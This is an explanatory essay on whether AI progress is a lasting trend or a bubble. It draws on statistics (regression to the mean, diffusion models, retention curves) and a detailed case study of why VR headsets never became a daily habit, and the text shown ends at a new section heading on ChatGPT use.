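# Will AI progress last, or is it a bubble that will revert to the mean?

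## What could last, and what could revert?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in the 2020s, and people disagree about whether the gains will last. Some expect AI to go the way of the virtual reality headset, which people bought in a burst of interest and then stopped using. Others point to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022 and that more than a billion people now use every week. Soon after ChatGPT's release, LexBlog (2023) quoted a technology reporter who found it funny that a text box had caught the world's attention after companies had spent billions promoting virtual reality and cryptocurrency.

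ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, using an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. Training and running a model both require calculations on specialized chips in data centers, and the amount of calculation is called compute. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Capability here means what an AI system can do, either on benchmarks or in real work.

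### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls AI a bubble may be predicting a fall in its capability, its rate of improvement, its use, or prices and investment. Any one of these four could fall without the others.

| What falls | What people would see | How it could happen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Level of capability | The best systems on offer fail at tasks that the best systems completed a year earlier | A company withdraws its strongest model, and people carry on with a weaker one |
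| Rate of improvement | New models still beat old ones, but by less each year | Progress stalls, and people go on using the existing models at work |
| Use | Fewer people open an AI product each week, and most newcomers soon stop | People tire of chatbots while developers keep building better ones |
| Prices and investment | AI share prices collapse, and spending on chips and data centers shrinks | Investors lose money on tools that keep improving and that people keep using |

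Economists usually reserve the word "bubble" for a period when asset prices stand far above what the assets will earn. Nobody knows future earnings, so people can disagree about whether a bubble exists, and even about whether it has ended. In March 2026 John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, told Fortune (2026) that the AI stock bubble had arguably burst already, judging by how stretched valuations were. Eight months later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the technology, announced what seemed to be the burst. He cited six-month drops of 29 percent in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia and 54 percent in those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

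The sell-off that November is a good test of whether some of the four claims can be true while others are false. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10 percent in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Yet Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Croucher interprets the fall as investors' judgment on how companies finance AI, and cites the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when many network builders went bankrupt but demand eventually caught up with capacity.

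Marcus allows that there is an argument that AI systems are improving, but replies that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. The investor David Cahn agrees with him about the money. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) calls the spending on chips and data centers unsustainable, but reports that capabilities are "jumping upwards". Cahn has a stake in that report because he invests in young AI companies, and part of his evidence is a product demonstration. He and Marcus disagree about capability, and share prices cannot settle that disagreement, because a model can do exactly what it could do before Nvidia's shares fell.

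Fund managers' opinions have the same limit. In Bank of America's November survey, a record net 38 percent of them said that companies were overinvesting in AI. In *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, Stringham (2026), who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, takes this as a sign that investors now separate spending from results. Stringham compares asking whether AI is overvalued to asking the same about the internet in 1996, when parts of it were wildly overvalued and other parts undervalued. *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, lists a broader set of warning signs: investment levels, data center construction timelines, adoption, the price of AI products, competition between companies and public trust. These cover money and use well, but none of them measures what the systems can do.

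Investment, use and model improvement can still affect one another. Compute costs money, so a long fall in investment could slow model improvement, and a fall in use would cut the revenue that pays for new models. But these are causal arguments that need their own evidence.

### Regression to the mean

People who expect AI to "revert to the mean" are borrowing a term from statistics. Francis Galton popularized the idea in the 1880s after comparing the heights of parents and their children: very tall parents had tall children, but on average the children stood closer to the ordinary height than their parents did. The same thing happens whenever someone picks out an extreme measurement that owes something to chance and then measures again. If the average and the spread of scores stay the same between the two occasions, the rule is:

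expected second score = μ + r(x − μ)

Here μ is the average for the whole group, x is the first score, and r is the correlation between repeated measurements. When r is 1, the second score equals the first, and when r is 0, the first score doesn't help predict the second.

In an invented example, a test has an average score of 100 and a correlation of 0.8 between one sitting and the next. Someone who scores 120 has an expected retest score of 100 + 0.8 × (120 − 100) = 116. They are expected to keep four fifths of their lead over the average, and the other fifth was probably luck.

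This happens because average people far outnumber those with higher scores. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* (Troy, 2020) gives the example of a quality-of-life questionnaire. A million people have a true score of 50, ten thousand have a true score of 60, and a hundred have a true score of 70. The questionnaire is right for 98 percent of people, 10 points too high for 1 percent, and 10 points too low for another 1 percent. Of the people who get a 60, about 9,800 have a true score of 60, 10,000 are average people whose result was too high, and only one is a 70 whose result was too low. If they all answer the questionnaire again, their average will drop to about 55, even though nobody's life has got worse.

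Troy also simulated a trial of a treatment that does nothing, with a correlation of 0.8. A group of patients who began 3.5 points below the average ended 2.8 points below it, or 0.8 times as far, and a careless doctor would credit the treatment for the change. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* (Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues, 2026) describes several formulas that correct for this by shrinking an observed value toward the population average according to the correlation. However, health researchers seldom dealt with the problem in the 102 applied studies that the paper reviewed.

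Regression to the mean can also occur in AI testing. Suppose a company runs twenty versions of a model on a benchmark and publishes the best result. Some of that result is likely to be luck, and the winning version would tend to score lower on a second run. This is a good reason to distrust a single record score, but not to expect next year's models to be worse, because testing a new model is different from retesting an old one.

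### Why a rising quantity does not return to its old average

The formula assumes a fixed average. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*, a set of teaching notes on forecasting, calls a series of measurements stationary when its statistical properties, such as its mean and variance, stay constant over time. Daily temperature, adjusted for the seasons, is nearly stationary over a few years. A series with a trend is not stationary, because its expected value keeps moving in one direction. According to the notes, if a series rises consistently, its past average will always underestimate its future average.

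Some rising series return to their trend line. Suppose the best AI score on an open-ended scale follows a line that climbs 10 points a year. This year the line is at 150 and the best model scores 156. If half of such a gap usually carries over to the following year, the expected score next year is 160 + 0.5 × 6 = 163. The score would regress toward the line, with the gap shrinking from 6 points to 3, but it would still rise by 7 points. The expected score would fall only if this year's model were more than 20 points above the line. The line's average over the past ten years, 105, plays no part in this calculation.

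Other series have no line to return to. In a random walk, each value is a random step away from the previous one, so the effect of a lucky jump doesn't fade. Some AI progress may work like this. A team that finds a better training method by luck can reuse it in its next model, and competitors can copy it.

None of this guarantees that the line will keep rising. A trend fitted to past data describes past data, and its slope can change.

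### The growth rate is a different matter

The serious form of the reversion claim is that AI's recent pace is abnormal and will slow, since a growth rate can have a long-run average even when the level has none. Economic growth is the best-studied parallel. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) compared growth in income per person from one decade to the next in as many as 142 countries. They found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.36, so a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicted its growth in the next. Growth had historically averaged about 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Forecasters kept ignoring how weakly fast growth persists. Paul Samuelson's 1961 economics textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and until the end of the 1980s many people expected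 Japan to keep growing faster than every other country.

Pritchett and Summers estimate that about 30 percent of unusual growth carries over to the next decade. If average growth is 2 percent a year, a country growing at 9 percent would be expected to grow at 2 + 0.3 × (9 − 2), or about 4 percent, over the following decade. That would be a severe slowdown, but the country would still end the decade about 50 percent richer, because income keeps rising as long as growth stays positive.

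The timing of a reversion is harder to predict. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2015), the National Bureau of Economic Research's digest of the study, notes that China's rapid growth had already lasted three times as long as a typical episode, and that such episodes often end abruptly. A forecaster who expected an episode of typical length would have predicted the end of China's rapid growth too early, possibly by decades, and one who waited for a gradual slowdown as a warning might not have got one.

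It is debatable how much of this applies to AI. Pritchett and Summers could calculate an average and a correlation because they had many countries to compare, but there is only one history of AI. A forecaster has to choose what to compare it with (earlier decades of AI research, other kinds of software, all new technologies), and that choice largely determines what "the mean" is. The parallel justifies some caution about extending a straight line from three or four remarkable years, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of any slowdown.

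Growth can also slow because it nears a limit. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling, as a bacterial population does when it fills a dish. Its early part looks almost the same as endless exponential growth, so people can look at the data on AI and disagree about where the curve bends. A technology at the top of its S-curve has stopped improving but is still as good as it has ever been, whereas prices fall when a financial bubble bursts.

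### What "fading" could mean for a trained model

A trained language model does not lose its abilities through age or disuse, as people can. It is a large file of numbers, and running it does not change them. If someone stores a copy today and runs it the same way ten years from now, it will have the same abilities, though its knowledge of the world will be out of date and it may seem weak compared with newer models.

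Talk of fading capability must therefore refer to something else. Often it refers to slower improvement, which users who are used to large jumps call decline. It can also refer to a real loss for customers, when a company switches off an expensive model, restricts who can use it, or puts a cheaper one behind the same product name. Withdrawing a model is much harder when the developer has published its file, since anyone with a copy and enough hardware can keep running it.

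Finally, the gains may never have been real. Benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, so that the model was recalling answers. The developer may have tuned the model to the test, or published the luckiest of many runs. When researchers then test the unchanged model on newly written questions, its score drops.

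## Which signs separate a lasting technology from a fad?

A stored model keeps its abilities even if nobody runs it, so we need separate evidence on whether people will keep using AI. The most direct evidence is retention, the share of a product's new users who still use it later. Analysts measure retention for a cohort, the people who started in the same period, and plot it month by month as a retention curve. The curve falls toward zero for a fad, but for a habit it flattens after an initial drop, when people who were only curious leave.

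Investors in young companies rely on these curves. *What Is Retention?*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, treats a flattening curve as a sign that some of the people who tried a product found it worth returning to, and a higher plateau as a sign of a healthier product. Sequoia's *Evolution of a Product* adds that a strong product's curve can turn upward when people who left come back.

### Two apps with the same sign-ups

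Suppose a face-swapping app and a bus timetable app each gain 1,000 new users a month. The face-swapping app loses half its remaining users every month. The timetable app loses 60 percent of each month's new users after their first month, but none after that.

| Month | Sign-ups so far, each app | Active users, face-swapping app | Active users, timetable app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
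| 2 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,750 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 1,969 | 3,000 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 5,400 |
| 24 | 24,000 | 2,000 | 10,200 |

Sign-ups never distinguish the two apps. The number of active users is also misleading at first, because the face-swapping app is ahead in month 2 and only just behind in month 3. It then levels off near 2,000 users (1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)), because at that size it loses as many people each month as it gains. The timetable app keeps 400 people from every cohort, so it has 10,200 users in month 24 (1,000 + 23 × 400).

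The retention curves separate the apps sooner, although the face-swapping app looks more durable at first. One month after joining, 50 percent of its users remain, compared with 40 percent of the timetable app's users. After two months the figures are 25 and 40 percent, and after six months they are 2 and 40 percent. If both apps stopped attracting newcomers after month 24, ten months later the face-swapping app would have about two users left and the timetable app would have 9,600.

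Companies sometimes condense this into one number. Sequoia's "quick ratio" divides the number of new and returning users by the number of users lost. In month 2, the ratio is 2 for the face-swapping app and 1.7 for the timetable app. By month 24, the face-swapping app has stopped growing and its ratio has fallen to 1, while the timetable app's ratio is still 1.7.

No real product keeps all its users. If the timetable app lost 2 percent of its settled users each month, it would level off near 21,000 users instead of growing forever. Over half a year its retention would fall only from 40 to 35 percent, which is easy to mistake for a flat line. So a few months of data can rule out a quick fad, but not a slow decline.

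The first people to try a product are often its keenest users, so later cohorts may leave faster. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, describes a version of this among AI models. Some models keep a core of early users after excitement shifts to newer ones, while others lose users from every cohort at the same high rate.

But leaving one model is different from giving up AI. In *The Diffusion of Services*, Libai, Muller and Peres (2009) distinguish churn, when a customer switches to a competitor, from disadoption, when the customer leaves the category. Someone who drops ChatGPT for another chatbot lowers ChatGPT's retention but still uses AI. Only disadoption is evidence that AI is a fad, and one company's figures seldom separate it from churn.

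### Other signs of a habit

Retention figures are often private, and they say little about why people stay. Five other signs help.

How often people use a product matters because daily use becomes routine, while people easily forget something they open once a month. A fair test compares how often people use the product with how often they need it. Hardly anyone uses tax software every week, but many people return to it every year.

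A widening range of uses is a good sign, because a novelty usually has only one. If people who first used a chatbot for help with a letter start using it for recipes and spreadsheets too, they have several independent reasons to return, and a better recipe app would remove only one of them.

When people pay for a product, they show that they value it above other things they could buy. Renewals are stronger evidence than first purchases because the buyer has already used the product. Both are weaker evidence when the seller charges less than the service costs to provide, because some customers would leave at the full price. Forgotten subscriptions also inflate the number of renewals.

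When a product replaces an older habit, going back takes effort. People who have stopped buying paper maps would have to buy new ones and relearn how to read them. A product that is only another way to spend an evening competes with everything else people could do that evening.

Finally, a technology is more likely to last if people who aren't enthusiastic about technology use it. Enthusiasts enjoy new devices for their own sake and may move on when the next one comes out. An accountant who dislikes gadgets but uses one probably finds it useful.

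All five signs require that people chose the product. Companies can raise usage figures by bundling, or building a new feature into a product people already use. Someone who sees an AI-written summary above their web search results has used AI in a sense, but did not ask for it. An office worker whose employer bought software with a built-in assistant may count as a licensed user without ever opening the assistant. Better evidence comes from people who open a separate app, pay for the feature by itself, or keep it on when they could easily turn it off.

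3D television shows how bundling can make demand look higher than it is. Manufacturers began selling 3D sets widely in 2010, after the success of the film *Avatar*. The research firm DisplaySearch counted about 2 million shipped that year and more than 40 million in 2012. But 3D had become a standard feature of many better televisions, so millions of those sets went to people who simply wanted a good television. Watching in 3D required special glasses, and there was little to watch in 3D. The sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel in 2013, and by 2017 the last big manufacturers still offering the feature, LG and Sony, had dropped it.

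The smartphone showed most of the signs of a habit within a few years of the first iPhone's release in 2007. Owners carried it everywhere, used it many times a day and paid a monthly bill for it. They kept finding new uses for it as developers wrote more apps. It also displaced older devices. Annual shipments of digital cameras fell from about 121 million in 2010 to about 15 million in 2019, according to the Japanese camera makers' association. Smartphones spread far beyond enthusiasts, and the Pew Research Center found that 35 percent of American adults owned one in 2011 and 81 percent in 2019.

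### What the standard model of adoption leaves out

Forecasters have a standard equation for how new products spread, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

new adopters = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

M is the number of people who will ever adopt the product, and N is the number who already have, so M − N people have yet to adopt it. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which those remaining people adopt without influence from existing users, for example after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of existing users. It is multiplied by N/M, the share of the market that has adopted, because word of mouth grows as more people have the product.

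A market of a million people might have p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, which are close to the averages researchers have found across many products. At launch, people would adopt at a rate of 0.03 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 a year. Once 400,000 people have the product, the rate would be (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.4) × 600,000, or about 109,000. Once 900,000 have it, the rate would fall to about 37,000, because few people are left to persuade. Sales would peak after (ln q − ln p)/(p + q) years, or just over six, according to the formula in the survey *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

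Total adoption follows an S-curve, while yearly sales follow a bell curve. Falling sales can therefore mean that nearly everyone who wants the product has it. But a fad's sales also rise and fall, so a sales chart alone may not show whether the market is saturated or buyers have lost interest.

Bass designed the model to predict first purchases, and when he tested it on eleven durable goods, it predicted the sales peak well. Abandonment doesn't matter for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for judging a fad, and the model can't show it because N, the cumulative number of adopters, can never fall. Someone who buys a headset and stops using it still counts as an adopter, and in the equation still encourages other people to buy one.

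Libai and colleagues compare a new service to a leaking bucket, and add the leak to the equation:

net change in users = [p + q(1 − δ)N/M](M − N) − δN

Here N is the number of current users and δ is the rate at which they leave. Departures reduce N directly and also weaken word of mouth, since only people who stay recommend the service. With δ = 0.2 a year, use in the market above would level off at about 46 percent of the million people instead of reaching all of them. The paper estimates that American online banks would gain about 8.9 million subscribers by cutting attrition from 16 to 5 percent.

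This version assumes that people who leave may return, as some early customers of online banking did once it became easier to use. If leavers never returned, the number of users would eventually fall to zero, whatever the other values. Libai and colleagues rejected the assumption that leavers never return, partly because it did not fit the evidence on real services. But they fitted their category model to cell phones, cable television and online banking, all of which succeeded. It is less clear that people return to a disappointing product once its makers have stopped improving it.

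The model is also least reliable before adoption accelerates, which is when people most want a forecast. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016) reports the criticism that the model needs considerable data from around the point of acceleration, when a forecast is much less useful. Before that point, very different values of M can fit the same few sales figures.

### Does hype follow a cycle?

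People who expect AI to disappoint and then recover often cite the hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. It shows a new technology passing through a "technology trigger", a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment", a "slope of enlightenment" and a "plateau of productivity". Gartner presents the chart to clients as a view of how a technology will evolve. If the chart were reliable, a slump in enthusiasm for AI would be a normal stage on the way to success.

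Researchers who tested the chart found problems with it. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) reviewed 46 technologies on Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. They compared the placement of three (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal) with counts of news articles and web searches. They strongly criticized the method and urged Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases, and their results did not match the firm's reports.

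For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany read every emerging-technology chart from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. *The Economist* later extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Cloud computing became common without a bust. Of the technologies that did have a bust, about six in ten never recovered, including home 3D printers.

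Mullany attributes the hype cycle's appeal partly to survivor bias, because people remember the technologies that succeeded. *The Economist*'s estimate implies that of 100 technologies in the trough, 60 disappear and 40 recover. Someone who later looks at familiar technologies and asks which ones had a bad patch will find only the 40 that recovered. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, points out that its promoters use the hype cycle to present failure as a stage before success.

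The six-in-ten figure doesn't give the probability that AI fails. Gartner's analysts place technologies on the chart by judgment, and the management scholar Ethan Mollick told *The Economist* that such "vibe-based data" allows few definite conclusions. The charts are also inconsistent from year to year. Gerard notes that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak, and a technology that vanishes from the chart may have a new name or have become ordinary. Many technologies also enter the trough with hardly any customers, which puts them in a different position from a product with hundreds of millions of regular users.

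### Age says very little

The last argument is based only on a technology's age. According to the Lindy effect, the longer something that does not wear out has existed, the longer it can be expected to continue. A book that has been in print for fifty years will probably outlast one that came out last month. By this reasoning, chatbots are too new for us to expect them to last.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave a related argument a precise form in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993). Suppose that someone observes a thing at a random moment in its total lifetime. There is then a 95 percent chance that the moment falls in the middle 95 percent of that lifetime, after the first 2.5 percent and before the last 2.5 percent. If f is the fraction of the lifetime that has passed and T is the present age, then:

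remaining life = T(1 − f)/f

Something of age T has T/39 left if it is 97.5 percent of the way through its life (f = 0.975), and 39T left if it is only 2.5 percent of the way through (f = 0.025). Gott had tried the idea on the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. He used the middle 50 percent, which gives a range from T/3 to 3T, and predicted that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

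ChatGPT is four years old, so the 95 percent range for its remaining life runs from about five weeks to 156 years, and the 50 percent range from 16 months to 12 years. Both ranges are too wide to be much help to someone deciding whether to build a business on it.

Even these ranges depend on two doubtful choices. The first is to assume that the question is asked at a random moment, though people usually ask how long a technology will last when it is new and widely discussed. The second is which starting date to use. AI as a field of research goes back to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and an age of 70 years gives a range from under two years to 2,730 years.

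The iPhone was four years old in 2011, and the mass-market 3D television was four years old in 2014. Gott's rule, which uses only a technology's age, gives both the same range of remaining life at that point, from five weeks to 156 years. Retention and daily use would have distinguished them, because by then people were looking at their phones all day and had mostly stopped putting on their 3D glasses.

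## Why did VR headsets not become a daily habit?

Virtual reality (VR) headsets have outlasted 3D television, but they never became a daily habit for most people. A headset holds a small screen in front of each eye and tracks the wearer's head, so the picture changes as if the wearer were looking around a real place. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion. In 2021 it renamed itself Meta, after the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual spaces where it expected people to meet, play and shop. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade (Cripps, 2026, *Meta Reverses Horizon Worlds VR Shutdown Days After Announcing It*). Five years later, Meta is slowing its investment in VR to put AI first.

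### How many owners kept using them

In October 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Meta documents about the Quest, the company's line of headsets that work without a computer. More than half of Quests were no longer in use six months after purchase, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta's flagship metaverse Horizon Worlds struggling to attract and retain users*. *Mark Zuckerberg’s metaverse is getting slammed in internal documents* (Mollman, 2022) reported that retention had also dropped in each of the previous three years.

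A product can lose half its newcomers without being a fad. The three-year decline is worse news for VR because it suggests that newer owners gave up sooner than earlier ones, even though many of them had a better headset. The Quest 2, released in 2020, had a sharper screen and a faster chip than the first Quest and cost $100 less.

Horizon Worlds, the social app meant to bring people into the metaverse, did worse. Meta wanted 500,000 monthly users by the end of 2022, then cut the target to 280,000, and had fewer than 200,000 that October. Most users did not return after the first month. Only 9 percent of the virtual worlds that members built ever drew 50 or more visitors. By February 2023 the app had just over 200,000 monthly users and a weekly retention rate of 11 percent, according to *Meta’s flagship metaverse is floundering, and it wants teens to rescue it* (Meyer, 2023). Roblox, a gaming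 platform popular with children, had about a thousand times as many users.

More recent figures look better, but they all come from Meta. Its director of games, Chris Pruett, said in 2024 that the Quest 3 had higher retention than the company's earlier headsets. A year later he wrote in *The Past, Present, and Future of Developing VR and MR with Meta* that customers spent 30 percent more time per month in VR in 2024 than in 2023. In March 2026 he announced that the Quest had more unique users in 2025 than ever before, according to UploadVR's *Quest Users Hit Record High In 2025*.

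So we can't say that VR use has simply fallen since 2022. But heise online's *Meta, Virtual Reality and the Principle of Hope* points out that Meta has never published the number of active users, and that it is unclear how often people put their headsets on. A count of unique users can include someone who played for one afternoon. It can also rise while sales fall, if new and returning users outnumber those who stop.

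### Sales, and where to draw the category

Shipments of VR headsets fell 12 percent in 2024, the third yearly decline in a row, and were still falling in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports an 18 percent year-over-year drop in the second quarter. Omdia counted 1.9 million headsets and glasses in the first half of 2026, down 38.7 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*. But IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports that the market grew 5.1 percent in the second quarter.

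IDC's total rose because it includes display glasses. These look like thick sunglasses, usually connect to a phone or computer by cable, and show the wearer a floating screen, mostly for watching video. IDC's "extended reality" category, which contains most of them, grew 79.8 percent. Its "virtual reality" category fell 37.6 percent, and its "mixed reality" category, for headsets that can also show the wearer's surroundings through cameras, fell 22.3 percent. Meta makes nine in ten mixed reality headsets.

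According to IDC, headset shipments fell by almost a quarter between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter a year later. Combined shipments of headsets and glasses still rose by about 5%, because glasses shipments grew by about 70%. Headsets' share of the total fell from about 71% to about 52%.

Omdia also counts display glasses, so their inclusion can't be the whole reason that its total fell while IDC's rose. The published shares and totals allow a rough comparison:

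| Research firm | Period in 2026 | Headsets | Glasses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Second quarter | −18% | +138% | Not given |
| IDC | Second quarter | −23% | +76% | +5.1% |
| Omdia, via Telecompaper | First half | −49% | +55% | −38.7% |

All three firms found that headset shipments fell and glasses shipments rose, but they cover different periods and disagree about the size of each change. Omdia found a much steeper fall in headsets, and glasses started from a smaller share in its data (10 percent of devices a year earlier, against 29 percent in IDC's).

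Whether VR faded depends on what counts as VR. Sales of headsets that surround the wearer with a virtual place are falling each year, but sales of all face-worn screens, including glasses, may be rising slightly. The regional figures give little sign that former Quest owners are switching to the glasses. IDC found growth of more than 85 percent in both China and Japan, but declines of about a quarter in both the United States and Western Europe.

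Meta's attempt has been expensive. Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses, had revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 6 percent because of lower Quest sales, and lost $4.13 billion, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). It spent about ten dollars for every dollar it took in. Meta can bear such losses because the whole company's revenue that quarter was $64.6 billion (Meta, 2026). Cripps puts the division's total operating losses from 2020 through 2025 at $83.6 billion. Meta expects it to lose another $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, then about $15 billion in 2027. Some of that money went into smart glasses rather than VR.

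### Why people stopped

Price is a good explanation for weak sales, but it does little to explain why headsets sit unused, since their owners have already paid for them. The Quest Pro, a $1,500 headset for professionals, "didn't sell", which Pruett blames mainly on its price and intended audience. The $299 Quest 3S sold well as a Christmas present in 2024. When Meta raised Quest prices in April 2026 to cover the higher cost of memory chips, the increase put more pressure on what Counterpoint Research calls "an already cooling market".

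Headset shipments fell in 2024 even though the Quest 3 had arrived in late 2023 with better specifications and color mixed reality, so a shortage of new products is a weak explanation for the decline. Counterpoint Research cites such a shortage as a reason for the 17 percent fall in shipments in the first quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *Is VR back from the dead?* (2026) notes that the discontinued Quest 2 still narrowly led the August 2026 survey of headsets used on Steam, the largest store for computer games. In October, Valve's new Steam Frame ranked fifth with a 5.49 percent share, according to *Steam Frame Is 5th Most Used PC VR Headset* (Johnson, 2026). Those percentages compare headsets with one another, so they can't show whether the Frame brought anyone new to VR.

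TechRadar attributes the Quest 2's popularity to pandemic lockdowns and a very low price. If that is right, sales later fell partly because demand returned to normal. The end of lockdowns may also help explain why retention fell, because people who had bought a headset while stuck at home now had more to do.

Owners who gave up more likely did so because they found too little to do. Meta's Oculus Go, a cheap headset released in 2018, sold well, but Pruett admits that its catalog "wasn't good enough to sustain an audience". The Go also tracked only head rotation, not movement through space. The Quest offers far more, and more than 100 of its apps each earned over $1 million in 2025. Even so, most owners buy many games after unboxing the headset and then never return to browse the store, according to Android Central's *Meta's head of Oculus Publishing debunked Quest Store 'theories'*. That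 looks like novelty wearing off, though Pruett says many owners come back to buy a specific game they heard about elsewhere.

Even a large catalog of games may not create a daily habit. Kevin Cale, an executive at a design agency, told Cripps that Horizon Worlds "sat too far outside everyday routines" and required people to buy new hardware and learn new behavior. The same is true of headsets generally. Unlike smartphones, they replaced few older devices.

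A social app also needs other people, and one of the internal documents from 2022 said that "an empty world is a sad world". Visitors who find nobody there leave, which makes the place emptier for the next visitor. But a shortage of headset owners can't fully explain Horizon's failure, because Gorilla Tag, a multiplayer game in which players move like apes, became a hit on the same headsets. In 2023 the head of Horizon admitted in an internal memo that competitors were serving teenagers and young adults much better.

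Meta later tried to get Quest owners to spend longer in VR by putting worlds from its Horizon Worlds app in the headset's store, according to WN Hub's *Meta Quest usage reached an "all-time high" in 2025*. It removed them after they did less for retention than expected, according to Outlook Respawn's *Meta Quest Hits All-Time Usage High as 100 Titles Pass $1M* (2026). The app has done better on phones, where its monthly users grew more than fourfold in 2025, as PocketGamer.biz's *Meta splits Quest and Horizon Worlds* reports. However, Meta was also paying creators to build for phones, and it didn't give the total number of users. In early 2026 Meta announced that it would close the VR version, then reversed the decision two days later when fans objected, so the VR version is still available but gets no new development.

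The evidence that discomfort kept people from using headsets daily is indirect. A Quest 3 weighs about half a kilogram, and some people feel sick when they see movement that their inner ear doesn't sense. Pruett recalls that when Oculus had only early development kits, nobody knew how to move a player through a virtual space comfortably. Meta's next VR device weighs only about 100 grams, so its designers evidently consider weight a problem. The growth of display glasses also fits this explanation, but glasses differ from headsets in purpose as well as weight, so we can't tell from their sales how much comfort matters.

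Isolation may also have kept people from using VR daily, because a headset covers the eyes and cuts the wearer off from anyone else in the room. The Quest 3's cameras can show the room in color, and its owners kept using it longer than owners of earlier models did. But the Quest 3 was also better in other ways, which could also explain the longer use. The teenagers who are now the Quest's most active users mainly play games with other people, so a headset does not isolate everyone who wears one.

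Some developers blamed their falling revenue on Meta's decision to open its store to everyone and promote Horizon Worlds in its phone app. Pruett says Meta tested this by keeping a comparison group of users on the old version. Opening the store changed total spending by less than 1 percent, and promoting Horizon lowered it by at most 3 percent. He attributes more of the decline to a change in the audience, as newer and younger customers spent less and the older ones also cut back.

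### What VR's defenders expect

Companies and governments still buy VR headsets for work. Counterpoint Research describes their demand as resilient, because they care less about price than consumers do. They use headsets to inspect digital copies of equipment and buildings, and increasingly to control robots from a distance or record data for training them. This demand is a good reason to expect headsets to survive, but it does not make VR a habit at home.

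Defenders of VR also point to its young audience. UploadVR reports that Pruett hopes today's teenagers will stay interested in VR as they grow up and start to want more polished games, though he calls this "only conjecture". For now, teenagers have little money and prefer free games. Meta has closed most of its game studios, and in January 2026 it laid off about 1,500 people from Reality Labs.

In 2025, Pruett predicted that adults who use a headset mainly as a private cinema would be "a major player" on the Quest by the beginning of 2027. In March 2026, UploadVR described them as a very small group.

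Glasses are the defenders' main hope. Meta already sells Ray-Ban AI glasses with a camera, speakers and a voice assistant, and Cripps reports that Zuckerberg said their sales had tripled in a year. They sell well partly because wearing them takes so little effort, but they don't create a virtual world. The Meta VR Glasses, due in spring 2027, are supposed to create one. They connect by cable to a small separate computer and will cost $1,299.99, not much less than the Quest Pro did.

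Zuckerberg still believes that VR is the path to everyday glasses that mix the digital and physical worlds. But he told investors in October 2026 that Meta would release new VR devices only after "major breakthroughs" and would slow its VR investment to focus on AI (GamesRadar+, *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*). Meta has announced no successor to the Quest 3. The Quest 2 and Quest Pro will get their last major software update by March 2027 (Luna, 2026, *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year*).

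### Better headsets did not create a habit

Oculus's first consumer headset, the Rift of 2016, needed a powerful gaming computer and a cable. The Quest 3, released seven years later, needed neither. The technology improved between the two in almost every way that engineers measure, yet retention fell for three years in the middle of that period. The improvements sometimes helped, as with the Quest 3, whose owners were more likely to keep using it than owners of earlier models, but VR still came nowhere near reaching a billion people.

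Higher benchmark scores therefore can't show whether people will keep using AI. VR's history doesn't show that they will stop, because a chatbot runs on a phone or computer they already own and so avoids the headset's problems of price and comfort. AI would resemble the VR of 2022 if new models kept scoring higher while each year's new users gave up sooner than the previous year's.

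## Have ChatGPT and similar tools become routine at home and at work?

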